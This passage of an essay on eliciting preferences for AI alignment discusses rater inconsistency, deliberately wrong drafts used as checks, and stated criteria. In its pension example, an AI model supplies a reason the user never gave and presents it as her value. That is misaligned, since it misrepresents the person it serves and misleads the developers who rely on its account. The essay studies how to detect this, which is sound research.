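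Repeating a question more times can show how someone's answers vary. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. Ten answers, unlike two, can help distinguish a person who wavers throughout from one who changes their mind once and sticks to the new view.

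Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated items in developers' existing datasets. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the AI offers to help. Another rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, but rated a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of harmful requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

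Removing inconsistent raters favors some views over others. In the dataset of harmful requests, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the others did, and leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient. But people who rate almost everything near 100 may have less room to be inconsistent, in which case removing the others would give them more influence whether or not they are better judges.

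Consistency also doesn't make an answer correct. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repetition test, even if the developer meant something else. And if the employee has come to believe she chose her fund for its fees, she will probably say so every time the provider asks.

Yun and colleagues included deliberately wrong drafts in a study where an AI answered questions on each participant's behalf. The AI produced four versions, based on the person's chats, their survey answers, random values, or the opposite of their views. Participants rated the versions without knowing which was which. On questions that participants had written themselves, the chat version averaged 4.83 on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), the survey version 4.62, the random version 3.70 and the opposite version 2.27.

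The random version is the most informative comparison because it used no information about the person and still scored above the middle of the scale. Some participants said it was so nice or so general that it could fit anyone. If the researchers had tested only the chat version, they might have attributed its entire score of 4.83 to the AI's knowledge of the person, but the random version scored only about 1.1 points lower.

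Opposite drafts are a much easier test, since participants usually recognized them at once and some said so aloud. A harder test would use a draft that accurately describes a different person, or the participant's own draft with one value replaced. The provider could show the employee "You value low fees" and "You trust your colleagues' judgment" and ask which mattered more when she chose her fund, because it would learn little if she could approve both.

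Wrong drafts could also change people's views, a risk that repeated questions don't carry. People who explained a political answer falsely presented as their own moved toward it, and the effect lasted at least a week. Researchers should therefore tell participants which drafts were false without first asking them to defend those drafts. They must also keep the wrong drafts out of the training data, because including them could introduce the errors the check is meant to find.

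Wu recommends methods in which raters state their criteria before they commit to a choice. Bell and colleagues use such statements from an earlier survey, in which people described how an AI should behave before talking to the models in the study. Respondents often mentioned safety, fairness and tone. In a different dataset, raters explaining why they preferred one answer to another mostly wrote about whether the answer was direct and addressed the question.

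The two groups were different people doing different tasks, which may account for some of the contrast. But Bell and colleagues also point out that models already avoid most harmful answers, so raters seldom get a chance to object to one. Someone who cares a lot about privacy may compare a hundred pairs of answers without privacy ever coming up. Asking people what they value before they compare answers can therefore reveal values that the comparisons would miss.

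People's stated criteria can still be wrong, as urgency was in the study of email assistance. A developer could check the criteria against what people then choose. Some reward models make this easier by scoring answers on separate criteria and weighting each one. The one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's clear preferences, but an AI had inferred its criteria from other people's choices. A developer could use the same method with criteria that people had stated in advance, and see which ones helped predict their choices.

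For the pension, the provider could ask the employee what matters to her before the assistant drafts anything. If she writes, "I'll go with what my colleague picked, she understands this stuff," and the draft says that she values low fees, the provider can see that the assistant supplied that reason. The provider can then ask her about fees before using that reason to choose her next fund. She may be too embarrassed to mention her colleague, which would make her statement incomplete, but it would still contain nothing that the assistant suggested.
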